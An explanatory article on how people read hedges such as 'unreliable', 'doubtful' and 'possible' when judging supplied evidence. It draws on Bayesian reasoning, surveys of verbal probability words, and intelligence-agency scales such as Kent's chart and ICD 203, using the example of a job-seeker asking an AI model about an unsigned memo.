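# How to express doubt about supplied evidence so that readers understand it the same way

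## What it means to doubt a piece of evidence

People who ask for advice often bring material such as a document, a screenshot, a news story or the abstract of a study. Supplied evidence is anything that a user, a search tool or another source gives to whoever must answer. It can be mistaken, forged, out of date or irrelevant. Whoever answers has to put any doubt into words, and readers have to work out from those words how much weight to give the evidence. Intelligence analysts, doctors and lawyers have long had to do this, and AI assistants now do too. The usual wordings ("unverified", "doubtful", "may not be reliable") are short and vague.

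Take a user with an offer of a job at a factory. The user pastes an unsigned page headed "internal memo", on which somebody has written that the plant will close in June, and asks an AI assistant whether to accept the job. The assistant replies: "This memo may not be reliable." That is a sensible reply, but it could mean at least four things:

- The source of the memo is often wrong.
- This particular report is probably false.
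- The memo is weak support for the idea that the plant will close.
- The plant is unlikely to close.

### Four objects of doubt

Doubt about a source concerns its reliability, which is how often its past reports turned out to be true. Nobody has that record for an unsigned page. Information credibility is how likely one particular report is to be true, given everything else one knows. A gossip who is usually wrong may pass on a plant's closing date that the company confirmed yesterday, and a careful plant manager may pass on one that the owners have since dropped. The Admiralty Code, a rating system intelligence services have used widely since the 1940s, rates source reliability and information credibility on separate scales. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested how people combine the two ratings.

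Evidential strength is a separate matter. It is how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. A page that anybody could have typed is weak evidence that the plant will close, even if every word on it later proves correct. The probability of closure is different from the strength of the memo, which is only one of many pieces of evidence about the plant. *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes incremental evidence, which is what a single item adds, from total evidence, which is the overall balance of reasons for and against. Closure can therefore remain unlikely despite a good document if it was very unlikely to begin with, or remain likely despite a worthless one if the plant has been losing money for years.

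"This report is probably false" means the same as "closure is unlikely" only when the memo claims nothing except that the plant will close. If the memo also says the plant will close in June, it may be wrong about the month, and the plant may still close in September. That would still matter to somebody who would start work there in May.

The assistant's reply also contains a hedge, a word or phrase such as "I think", "probably" or "might" that marks a statement as less than certain. Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* argues that a plain statement signals that the speaker knows what it conveys, and that a hedge suspends that signal. Here the hedge "may" applies to "not reliable", so the assistant has stopped short of calling the memo unreliable, and it has said nothing about whether the plant will close. *Hedged testimony* also points out that the question under discussion helps determine whether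 listeners take a phrase like "I think" as a hedge on an answer or as the answer itself. Something similar probably happens with the memo reply. Because the user asked about a job, they will be tempted to take a remark about the memo's reliability as a remark about whether the plant will close.

The word "reliable" also has no exact cutoff. In *Hedges*, a founding study of such words, Lakoff (1973) concluded that no single height separates tall Americans from the rest, because people are tall to a degree. Sources are likewise reliable to a degree, so "not reliable" might describe a source that errs nine times in ten or, if the stakes are high enough, one that errs one time in ten.

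### The arithmetic of the memo

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on these differences. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Write C for closure and M for the appearance of a memo like this one:

$$\frac{P(C \mid M)}{P(\text{not } C \mid M)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(M \mid \text{not } C)}$$

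The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. It is the usual measure of how strong evidence is. For a positive medical test result, it equals the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

Suppose the user had good reason, before seeing the memo, to put the chance of closure at 20%, or odds of 0.25 (20 to 80). How the memo should change those odds depends entirely on the likelihood ratio.

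| Likelihood ratio | Odds of closure after the memo | Chance of closure | What to do with the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% | Take it seriously |
| 2 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 33% | Discount it, but let it count |
| 1 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 20% | Ignore it |
| 0.5 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 11% | Count it against closure |

"Unreliable" fits every row except the first. With a ratio of 2 the memo is weak evidence of closure, and with a ratio of 1 it is no evidence. A ratio of 0.5 needs an unusual explanation, but not an absurd one. For example, a competitor might circulate fake closure notices mainly at plants that are doing well, to scare off recruits. A reader who has only the assistant's sentence cannot tell which row applies. A user who would turn down the job at any chance of closure above 30% will refuse it if they discount the memo, but accept it if they ignore the memo or treat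 it as evidence against closure.

In the same three rows, the chance of closure is below one half, so the assistant could truthfully add that the report is probably false. The user would still not know whether to be more or less worried than before. At a ratio of 2, for example, the report is probably false, but the user should be more worried, by 13 percentage points.

The row with a ratio of 1 is the pure case of what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes the support some evidence gave to a claim without supporting the opposite claim. An example would be learning that a bored student who knew nothing about the plant typed the memo as a joke. Many people who write "may not be reliable" presumably mean either this case or the milder one in the row above, but their words do not rule out the row below.

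A source's track record can provide a likelihood ratio. If the source is right equally often whether or not a plant is about to close, the ratio is its rate of being right divided by its rate of being wrong. A source that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 4, one that is right two times in three has a ratio of 2, a coin flip has a ratio of 1, and a source that is right a third of the time has a ratio of 0.5. Source reliability can differ greatly from information credibility. For example, because closures were uncommon, a report of closure from the source that is right two times in three has only a 33% chance of being true.

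Often, though, the doubt concerns a chain of steps. Juchli (2013), in *The evidential foundations of probabilistic reasoning*, a review of a book by the evidence scholar David Schum, explains that every item of evidence has a relevance (what the event would imply if it happened) and a credibility (whether it happened as reported), and that each further step in the reasoning generally weakens the item's force. Schum calls this inferential drag. For example, suppose that management has really decided to close 80% of the plants that go on to close and 10% of those that do not, since owners sometimes change their minds. Proof of the decision would have a ratio of 8 and raise the chance of closure from 20% to 67%. But the user has seen only an unsigned page. Suppose such a page appears in 75% of cases where there is a decision and 25% of cases where there is none. The page then has a 65% chance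 of appearing at a plant that will close and a 30% chance at one that will not, so the ratio falls to about 2.2 and the chance of closure is 35%. Doubt about who wrote the page makes it much weaker evidence of closure, but does not make it evidence against closure. A second screenshot of the same page would restore little of the lost strength, just as, in Juchli's example, two laboratories analysing a single DNA trace produce two results but not twice the evidence.

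### When a report changes one's view of its source

All of this assumes that the source's reliability is known. When it isn't, as with an unsigned memo, people tend to judge the source partly by its claims. For example, a stranger who says the Earth is flat immediately seems somewhat less credible. In several Bayesian accounts of testimony, a single report therefore changes both how much people believe the claim and how much they trust its source. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two most prominent accounts, which differ on what "unreliable" means.

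Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann treat a source as either perfectly truthful or a randomizer, whose reports have no connection with the facts. Suppose the memo's author has a 50% chance of being truthful, the prior chance of closure is still 20%, and a randomizer writes "the plant will close" half the time. The chance that the author is truthful and the plant is closing is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The chance that the author is a randomizer who writes "close" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which includes 0.05 for cases where the plant does close. The memo therefore had a 0.35 chance of appearing. Given the memo, the chance of closure is 0.15 / 0.35, or 43%, and the chance that the author is truthful is 0.10 / 0.35, or 29%. The memo makes the user more worried about the plant and less trusting of the author. If the same author had written that the plant would stay open, the chance that the author is truthful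 would have risen to 62%.

When an assistant passes on its doubt about a memo, the user can end up counting that doubt twice. The 43% chance of closure already allows for how surprising the memo was. If the assistant now tells the user that the author is only 29% likely to be truthful, and the user applies that lower figure to the same memo from the start, the chance of closure comes out at 31%, which is too low because it discounts the memo twice for the same surprise.

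Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allow reliability to range from always right, through random, to always wrong. A source at the bottom of the range is anti-reliable, meaning that its report is evidence for the opposite. A bad enough source can therefore push the probability of closure down to 11% or lower, whereas in the Bovens and Hartmann account the worst a source can do is leave it at 20%.

Neither account is a good way to find out whom to trust. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents who received ten reports from one source and revised their trust after each. Agents who began with no useful knowledge about the claim ended up barely more accurate than an agent who kept a fixed, moderate level of trust. Agents who began by mildly trusting a systematic liar did not discover the lying. Checking a source's past reports against what happened avoids this weakness, but it requires a record, and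 the memo has none. An assistant that calls the memo unreliable only because closure seemed improbable has told the user little beyond its own starting opinion about closure.

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, had 99 people rate how convincing a claim was on a scale from 0 to 10, then rate it again after learning who had made it. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Some participants were told that the speaker was a specialist nurse, and others that the speaker was a drug addict. On average, reliable speakers raised the ratings by 1.8 points and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7, or by 1.7 in a repeat with 79 new participants. If people had simply ignored unreliable speakers, their ratings would not have changed. The claim also affected how reliable the speaker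 seemed. In a companion experiment, unexpected claims lowered their speakers' reliability ratings by 1.1 points, although in the repeat that effect shrank to 0.2, too small to distinguish from zero.

The result applies to the memo only in part, because the participants read descriptions of people, some of whom had an obvious motive to mislead, and never saw the assistant's sentence. The experiment shows that readers are willing to take a report as evidence for the opposite, but not whether the word "unreliable" would make them do so. In other work, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their trust in a source that reports something unlikely. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2025) describes an experiment in which people kept learning from sources that they knew to be fully unreliable and should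 have ignored. Across these experiments, participants sometimes followed a bad source and sometimes believed the opposite of what it said, even when they should have ignored it.

### Two ways for the words to fail

Three people each put the probability of closure at 20% before reading the assistant's reply. If they put it at 33%, 20% and 11% afterwards, the reply has failed because their estimates now differ. The distance between those estimates is the between-person spread.

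Suppose that all three readers settle on 11%, but the assistant meant only that it could not tell who wrote the page. The spread is zero, yet all three have the wrong number. Surveys that ask people to put figures on single words can reveal disagreement between readers. Detecting a misreading that they all share also requires a record of what the writer meant. Fixing one problem may not fix the other. A phrase that everybody reads as 11% is still a poor way to convey "I could not check this".

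## Surveys that ask people to put numbers on hedges

Most of what researchers know about how much people differ in their reading of hedges comes from surveys of verbal probabilities, the hedges that express a degree of likelihood, such as "likely" or "doubtful". Since the 1960s, researchers have asked people, mostly students and medical staff, to put a percentage on each phrase. They have found fairly consistently that people roughly agree about the order of the phrases but disagree a good deal about the numbers.

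### Three ways to ask

The quickest method is to ask for the one percentage that best represents a phrase. But a reader who answers 20% for "unlikely" might also accept 5% or 35%, so other surveys ask for the lowest and highest percentages the phrase could describe. In a third method, which is closer to what a writer does, people see a percentage and choose the phrases that suit it.

Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989) tested 18 phrases with all three methods in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, using every multiple of 5% from 5% to 95% for the third. The results were highly consistent across methods, so the disagreement between readers is probably not caused by how researchers ask the question.

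An acceptable range still has hard edges. Someone who accepts "doubtful" for anything from 10% to 40% is unlikely to think that 40% fits well and 41% does not fit at all. Lakoff found the same difficulty with "tall". In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) dealt with it by giving each phrase a membership function, which grades how well every probability fits the phrase, from 0 for those it does not describe at all to 1 for those it definitely describes. Participants saw two spinners, with no numbers. Each spinner was a disc with two coloured sectors, and the size of a sector showed the chance that a pointer would land there. Participants judged how much better the phrase described one spinner than the other.

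Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, describe a way to turn such judgments into grades. Suppose a reader judges how well "doubtful" describes three spinners, which have a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of landing on yellow. For each pair of spinners, the reader moves an arrow along a line towards the one that the word describes better. If *R* is the arrow's position, from 0 at the second spinner to 1 at the first, the preference for the first spinner is 2*R* − 1. An arrow left in the middle gives 0, and an arrow pushed all the way to one end gives 1 or −1. Averaging the preferences for each spinner gives its score, and rescaling these scores to run from 0 to 1 gives the membership function.

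| Spinner | Preferred to 10% | Preferred to 30% | Preferred to 50% | Average | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 50% | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.47 | 0 |

For this reader, 30% fits "doubtful" best, 10% fits fairly well, and 50% fits worst. If the reader accepts any number with a grade above 0.5, the acceptable range includes 10% and 30%. If "unlikely" has a grade of only 0.6 at 30%, the reader will prefer "doubtful" for a spinner showing 30%. One curve therefore gives an answer to all three kinds of survey question. Wallsten and colleagues tested the last kind, and their curves predicted which of two phrases people would choose for a given spinner.

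A second reader might grade the same spinners 1, 0.4 and 0. The average of the two curves then peaks at 10%, which is wrong for the first reader. Rapoport and colleagues call such averaging across people meaningless, and they analysed each of their 20 graduate students separately. The students' curves differed substantially, but each student's curves hardly changed between two sessions, usually a day or two apart, with an average correlation of 0.86. This suggests that much of the spread comes from people having their own fairly settled meanings for these words, at least when the subject is spinners.

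### Which words of doubt hold together

Some of the best evidence that readers can agree on what a word of doubt means comes from the US government in 1964. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports the answers of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, State Department and Pentagon. The analysts' questionnaire listed 41 expressions. For each one, they could choose a number from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 or tick a box marked "Not Applicable". Wark counted an expression as having a consensus if at least 70% of people chose a number within 10 points of the most common answer.

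The analysts easily reached a consensus on "unlikely". Their most common answer was 20, and 80% of them answered between 10 and 30. Agreement was slightly higher for "probably not", at 85%. The most common answer for "seems unlikely" was also 20, but agreement was 68%, just short of a consensus, so adding "seems" may have made the analysts interpret "unlikely" less consistently. Agreement on "possibly" was only 53%.

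"Reportedly" was one of eight expressions for which at least a fifth of respondents ticked "Not Applicable". Their answer was reasonable, and it matters for supplied evidence, because "reportedly" marks a claim as second-hand without indicating how likely it is.

Two more recent surveys cover most of the other words people might use to express doubt. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (Willems, Albers and Smeets, 2019) had 881 Dutch speakers move a slider for each of 29 phrases, which appeared in ordinary sentences about, for example, whether a hotel is fully booked. *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted* (Ott) asked 131 US physicians about 27 words with no sentence around them. The last column of the table gives the number of sets of answers for each word in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*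 (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 21 studies of 35 expressions.

| Phrase | Dutch speakers: mean | US physicians: most common answer | Spread | Sets of answers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doubtful | 34 | not asked | for most of the 29 Dutch phrases, answers covered 30 to 40 points | 4 |
| unlikely | 16 | 10 | 80% of intelligence analysts between 10 and 30 | 14 |
| improbable | not asked | 5 | 78% of physicians gave an answer other than 5 | 8 |
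| possible | 47 | 50 (mean 35) | standard deviation of 23 points among physicians; Dutch answers from 20 to 70 | 22 |
| uncertain | 40 | 5 | standard deviation above 20 points among physicians; Dutch answers mostly from 20 to 50 | 11 |

"Doubtful" is the most relevant word for a study of doubt, but the evidence on it is the thinnest. In the Dutch survey, its mean was twice that of "unlikely". In an informal English-language poll on a blog, *Uncertain Times Need Clearer Words*, both words had a median of 20, and the most common answer was 10 for "doubtful" and 30 for "unlikely". The blogger calls the poll very unscientific and gives no sample size, so the Dutch survey deserves far more weight. But it measured a Dutch word, and the English one may express slightly more doubt. It remains unclear whether most English speakers take "doubtful" to mean "somewhat less likely than not" or simply "unlikely".

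That matters a lot for some decisions. The user with the factory job would turn it down if the chance of closure were above 30%. If the assistant calls closure "unlikely" and readers interpret the word as Wark's analysts did, at least four in five of them will take the job. If it calls closure "doubtful" and they interpret that as the Dutch respondents did, the average reader will put the chance at 34%, just above the cutoff.

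The results for "uncertain" are stranger. The Dutch respondents treated it much like "maybe", but the most common answer among the physicians was 5%. Only 16% of the physicians gave that answer, so it doesn't show how physicians in general read the word. Some may have rated how certain the writer was, and others how likely the event was. Both are natural ways to read "uncertain" on its own.

The data do not support Ott's conclusion that physicians misunderstand such words more than 90% of the time. Ott counts every answer except the most common one as disagreement, so a physician who puts "unlikely" at 12 counts as disagreeing with one who puts it at 10. Some of the measured spread must also be error. "Impossible" had a standard deviation above 20 points, although 77% of the physicians answered 0 and the middle 80% of answers covered fewer than 10 points. A few physicians must have given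 much higher numbers, perhaps because they misread the question.

### Why averages agree and readers do not

Survey averages vary much less than this disagreement suggests. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected averages for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, found almost identical medians among physicians, medical students and other professionals. In the Dutch survey, statisticians' averages never differed from everybody else's by more than four points.

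Mosteller and Youtz found that adding "very", or a negation such as "un-", roughly halves a word's average distance from the end of the scale. In the Dutch figures, "likely" had a mean of 75, which is 25 points from the top. Halving that distance puts "very likely" at 87.5 and "unlikely", measured from the bottom, at 12.5. The actual means were 86 and 16.

The rule also implies that "unlikely" is a stronger word than "likely". If the two were equally strong, their numbers would add up to 100. They add up to 91 in the Dutch survey and to 85 in the benchmark from Mosteller and Youtz, as restated in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026). An assistant that switches from "it is likely that the plant will stay open" to "it is unlikely that the plant will close" therefore makes a stronger forecast, on average, without intending to.

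Averages can be stable even when readers disagree widely, because averaging cancels out individual differences. Suppose readers' numbers for a phrase follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average from a survey of *n* people then has a standard error of 15/√*n*. For 70 people, the median sample size in the studies that Vogel and colleagues pooled, the standard error is 1.8 points. Two such surveys would typically differ by about 2 points, while two readers picked at random would typically differ by about 17. The difference between readers matters more here, because a doctor's report or an assistant's reply goes to one reader at a time.

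For the largest of these surveys, *Ratings of Orally Presented Verbal Expressions of Probability by a Heterogeneous Sample*, Beamen, Clarke and colleagues (1992) interviewed 966 Australian adults about 60 expressions. The averages matched findings from other countries, but the researchers considered the variation between people unacceptably high for most of the expressions. People with more education or more mathematics varied less, but this explained very little of the spread. The Dutch statisticians also agreed with each other no more than anyone else did, so practice with probabilities apparently does not teach people to use these expressions the same way.

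The agreement between averages also has limits. Vogel and colleagues found significant differences between studies for 29 of their 35 expressions. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies of the general public, the average for "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% and the average for "common" from 34% to 71%. People agree more on the order of phrases than on the numbers. Vogel and colleagues describe a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants put 23 phrases in a similar order but gave them quite different percentages.

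Recent work has not changed this picture, partly because much of it relies on old data. *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment on risk and decisions, did collect new numerical translations of verbal phrases and found standard deviations of 11 to 17 points. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) assembles a human benchmark from studies published between 1967 and 2022, reducing each phrase to one number, and compares language models with it. In one of those studies, for example, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%, which the benchmark records as 70%. A model that matches such a benchmark matches an average that is far from how many people read the phrase.

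### Why "possible" splits readers

Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as an exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. According to Willems and colleagues, some respondents took the word literally, as anything that is not impossible, so any percentage would do. Others thought of things that hardly ever happen, as in "barely possible". Petridis and colleagues describe the answers as split between near 0 and near 50. The average was about 37, a number few people in either group would choose, while language models asked the same question averaged about 51.

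Answers near 50 can mean "an even chance" or "no idea", and a job-seeker who starts at 20% should react to those two very differently. Somebody who thinks "possible" covers everything, but has to give one number, will tend to pick the middle. Wark's method of recording answers had the same effect. Sherman Kent of the CIA took "possible" to mean anything from 10 to 90, and Wark notes that the survey would have recorded this as 50.

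Membership functions can in principle separate these readings. Rapoport and colleagues drew 40 curves for "possible", two for each student. Of these, 22 had a single peak, six rose as the chance increased, three fell, and nine had no sensible shape. A student with a rising curve thought "possible" fitted a 77% chance better than an even one. A student with a falling curve thought it fitted 32% best, but that was the lowest chance shown, since the spinners for this word ran only from 32% to 77%. The experiment could not have shown whether anybody reserves "possible" for a chance of 5%, so it probably understates how much people's readings differ.

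If an assistant tells the job-seeker that closure is possible, a reader who understands that as "barely possible" will take the job, and a reader who understands it as an even chance will refuse it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express uncertainty, gives a range of 17% to 89% for "possible", which is wide enough to justify almost any decision about the plant.

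### Writers expect more agreement than there is

Differences in how people interpret hedges do harm mainly when writers don't allow for them. Brun and Teigen (1988), in *Verbal probabilities*, found that doctors underestimated these differences. For each of 14 phrases, the doctors gave a range meant to include 90% of other doctors' interpretations, but on average the ranges included less than 65%. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson later repeated the exercise with auditors and 23 phrases, and the auditors' ranges included 56%.

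These people were guessing about their own colleagues, which should be easier than guessing how an assistant's readers, who come from every profession and none, will interpret a hedge. Part of the explanation may be that each person's own meanings stay stable. If a doctor has used "unlikely" to mean about 15% for decades, nothing in that experience would lead them to suspect that a colleague means 30%. Feedback is also rare, since a reader who misjudges a hedge usually acts on the wrong number and never mentions it.

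Mosteller and Youtz asked a similar question in a survey of science writers, whose data they archived as *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions* (2006). Of the 637 writers surveyed, 238 replied. They gave their own percentage for each of 52 expressions, then the upper and lower limits they thought their readers would set. This is a good way to start measuring how writers misjudge their readers, but the survey did not include any readers to compare those estimates against.

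Writers and readers can also differ systematically. In Wark's survey, the policy officers, who read intelligence reports, consistently gave lower numbers than the analysts, who write them. The most common answer for "highly likely" was 90 among the analysts and 80 among the policy officers. For "unlikely", the most common answer in both groups was 20.

### What a number for an isolated word leaves out

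The sentence around a hedge affects how people read it, because they combine the hedge with what they already believe. In an example from Wallsten and colleagues, "It is likely that it will rain next June" suggests a higher chance of rain in Manchester than in Barcelona, because people know that Manchester is wetter. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* also recounts that several experiments found people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the consequences are more severe. A plant closure is severe for somebody about to move house for the job, so that reader may well take "possible" as a higher number than an outsider would.

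Leaving out the sentence does not solve the problem, because people may then each invent a different context. Willems and colleagues therefore used neutral sentences that named no particular hotel or team. No sentence consistently raised or lowered the answers, but the mean for a single phrase could differ by as much as 25 points between sentences, mostly for words in the middle of the scale.

Wark's results look more reassuring. When expressions from the list appeared in sentences from real intelligence documents, the most common answers stayed within 10 points of those for the expressions alone. But Wark tried only one sentence for each expression and did not regard the check as conclusive. Using one sentence per expression also cannot show whether answers shift when the background odds change, the issue in the rain example.

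The Australian interviewees also rated seven expressions presented as a sequence. Their answers were less variable and more symmetrical than for isolated expressions, presumably because seeing the alternatives helps people judge what each one means. Someone who reads "this is doubtful" in a chat window has no such list to compare it with.

A more basic gap is that almost all of these surveys ask how likely an event is, not how reliable a piece of evidence is. Samet's survey of labels for source reliability is a rare exception. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of the field, notes that "doubtful" and "uncertain" also describe theories and hypotheses, to which people seldom attach numbers. Dutch respondents put "doubtful" at 34% when asked about a team's chances of winning, but we can infer little from that about how readers understand "this screenshot is doubtful".

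One of Wark's questions asked readers about something the sentence did not directly address. The sentence said that the North Koreans had shown respect for US power and that the writers did not expect this attitude to change. Readers were asked how likely North Korea was to continue its provocations against South Korea, and their answers ranged from 5 to 95. Wark thought, fairly, that sentences like this were too long and complicated to make good survey questions. But the job-seeker who reads the shorter sentence "this memo may not be reliable" and wants to know about the plant has much the same problem.

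Finally, the surveys record the probability a reader settles on, but not how much the words changed it. Someone who translates "unlikely" as 16% might have started at 5% or at 60%, and the survey answer would be the same. To measure how "may not be reliable" changes a reader's view of the plant, a researcher would have to ask for the chance of closure both before and after the reader sees the reply.

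## Intelligence-service standards for likelihood and confidence

If readers have their own fairly settled meanings for words such as "unlikely", one remedy is to define these words in advance and require writers to follow the definitions. Intelligence services have tried this since the early 1950s. Their directives, recollections and internal complaints document how professionals misunderstand each other's hedges. These sources contain few measurements, so they show what can go wrong better than how often it does.

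### The Yugoslavia estimate

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their best joint judgment for the government, on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. The estimate called an attack "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the draft, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days after its release what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered that he had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members the same question. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

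The planning staff took the phrase to mean a much lower probability than Kent did, and its writers' numbers differed by up to 60 percentage points. About twenty specialists had worked on the text and the agencies' representatives had approved it, apparently without anyone noticing the disagreement. The vague wording may even have helped the text get approved, because board members who thought an attack unlikely and those who thought it probable could both sign it. This disagreement troubled Kent more than the planners' misreading did, because the board might have been agreeing only on words for months.

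The evidence for this episode comes from one person, who was recalling a single phrase 13 years later and had a remedy to promote. The board members also gave their odds only after the estimate had gone out. But the spread in their odds is believable, because later surveys found similarly wide ranges for "possible".

### Kent's chart and the "poets"

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, first listed 11 phrases and tried to give each its own odds. They soon gave this up because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and readers would not have recognized them from the words. They then started from the numbers and allowed only five steps between impossibility and certainty.

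| Phrase | Chance | Give or take | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

This chart is an early translation key, a published table that assigns a range of probabilities to each approved word. It has no phrase for a chance of 15%, which falls between the bottom two rows. Kent also told readers that "unlikely" meant about one chance in four, although the chart puts its synonym, "probably not", at 30%.

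Kent accepted "we doubt" and "doubtful" as further synonyms for "probably not". That puts "doubtful" between 20% and 40%, a range that includes the Dutch survey's mean of 34%. But Kent was recording the usage that drafters had come to accept, and had not asked readers. He also saw that this row could mislead. A 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but a reader who is told it is "improbable" will probably take that more negatively than the writer intended. Kent's only advice was to use a few more words.

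Kent did not include "possible" in the five steps. He reserved it for important events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate. His first rule was that it must never take a modifier. "Serious possibility" breaks this rule because "serious" suggests odds without stating them. The rule also covered "may", "might", "could" and "perhaps", so it excluded "might well". In Kent's usage, "This memo may not be reliable" tells the job-seeker only that the memo is neither certainly reliable nor certainly unreliable, which they could have assumed without being told.

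Kent was hardest on phrases that let a writer avoid a judgment while seeming to make one. A writer who uses "apparently" or "seems" usually doesn't say who it seems so to, or why. Kent thought "reportedly" on its own was the most serious case. The reports that reach an intelligence service range from almost certainly true to almost certainly nonsense, so the word alone doesn't show how likely a claim is to be true. Many of the people in Wark's survey declined to assign a number to "reportedly".

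Kent also had to decide how to interpret phrases that combine two hedges, such as "we believe it likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, the phrase would literally mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Kent decided that "likely" expresses the odds and "we believe" adds only modesty, but readers may not know that.

Some of Kent's colleagues resisted the whole scheme. He called them "poets" and himself a "mathematician". One poet objected that artificial definitions give language a false precision. The poets also valued phrases such as "may well", which let them suggest some likelihood when the evidence could never support "probably". Kent replied that this was a way of saying something without saying it.

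The poets' better argument was about readers. Many readers are poets too, so a writer who chooses "probable" for its exact place on a chart may get through to them no better than one who aims at a general impression. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. A chart can't solve the problem by itself, because only writers have to follow it.

The "poets" prevailed, at least for a time. Kent gave up trying to put the chart in the back of every National Intelligence Estimate, and other offices went on using the same words with other meanings. When photo interpreters called a building a "possible" missile site, they meant that this was its most likely use, which Kent would have called "probable". The letter-number system for rating reports put "possibly true" in the middle of its truth scale. A reader who had learned one set of meanings would have misread documents that used another.

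### Percentages and letters at the Defense Intelligence Agency

Kent's chart had more success at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which later printed it inside the covers of its estimates. The agency then went further, as *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) recounts from declassified memos and interviews. Senior Pentagon officials, especially Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth, had complained for years about phrases such as "it is believed". Daniel Graham and Samuel Wilson, two generals who led the DIA in the mid-1970s, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could be more precise too.

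In January 1976, DIA analysts began adding two ratings to the judgments in selected reports: a percentage for the probability that the judgment was valid, and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material (A for high, B for medium, C for low). A forecast that the plant will close might have been rated "30%" and "C". These ratings separate the chance of closure from the quality of the memo, whereas the assistant's sentence about the memo combines them.

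At the end of the trial, the agency asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages but showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July 1976 the DIA extended the percentages to all major judgments in one of its main series of reports and dropped the letters. Marchio traces the use of the percentages until at least August 1977 and thinks they probably lasted in some form for another two years.

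The survey measured approval among the 17% of readers who chose to answer. It did not test whether readers understood the ratings or acted on them sensibly. Respondents thought that the percentages increased their confidence in the information, which is a little worrying because a percentage could do that whether or not it was accurate. It is unclear why they were cool towards the letters. They may have found them confusing, or redundant, or useless, since readers can't tell from a C alone what is wrong with a source.

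Marchio found no definitive reason why the experiment ended. Its sponsors left, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Few users seem to have missed it. A 1977 study that drew on interviews with 97 producers and consumers of intelligence found them content with "probably" and "likely", although the study conceded that such words do not mean the same to all readers. Several analysts in the trial feared that a percentage would make a hunch look more precise than it was. Another DIA analyst recalled that some colleagues had too little training and that nobody consistently tracked whether the judgments came true. Without such a record, nobody could tell whether events rated at 30% happened about 30% of the time. Nothing in this history suggests that readers misunderstood the percentages, so the history is weak evidence against using numbers.

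### The current scales

The main US standard today is Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued it in 2007 and replaced it with a new version in 2015. *Analytic Standards*, the 2015 version, requires analysts who express a likelihood to take their terms from a list with seven bands. ODNI has since amended the directive twice, but the amendments concern the official who handles complaints about analysis and annual training, and neither changed the rules on likelihood or confidence.

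British analysts use a similar list, the Probability Yardstick. It started in Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, in the early 2000s, and the current version appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms | US range | UK terms | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
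| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| no separate term | | realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | no term | |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | likely, probable | 55–75% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
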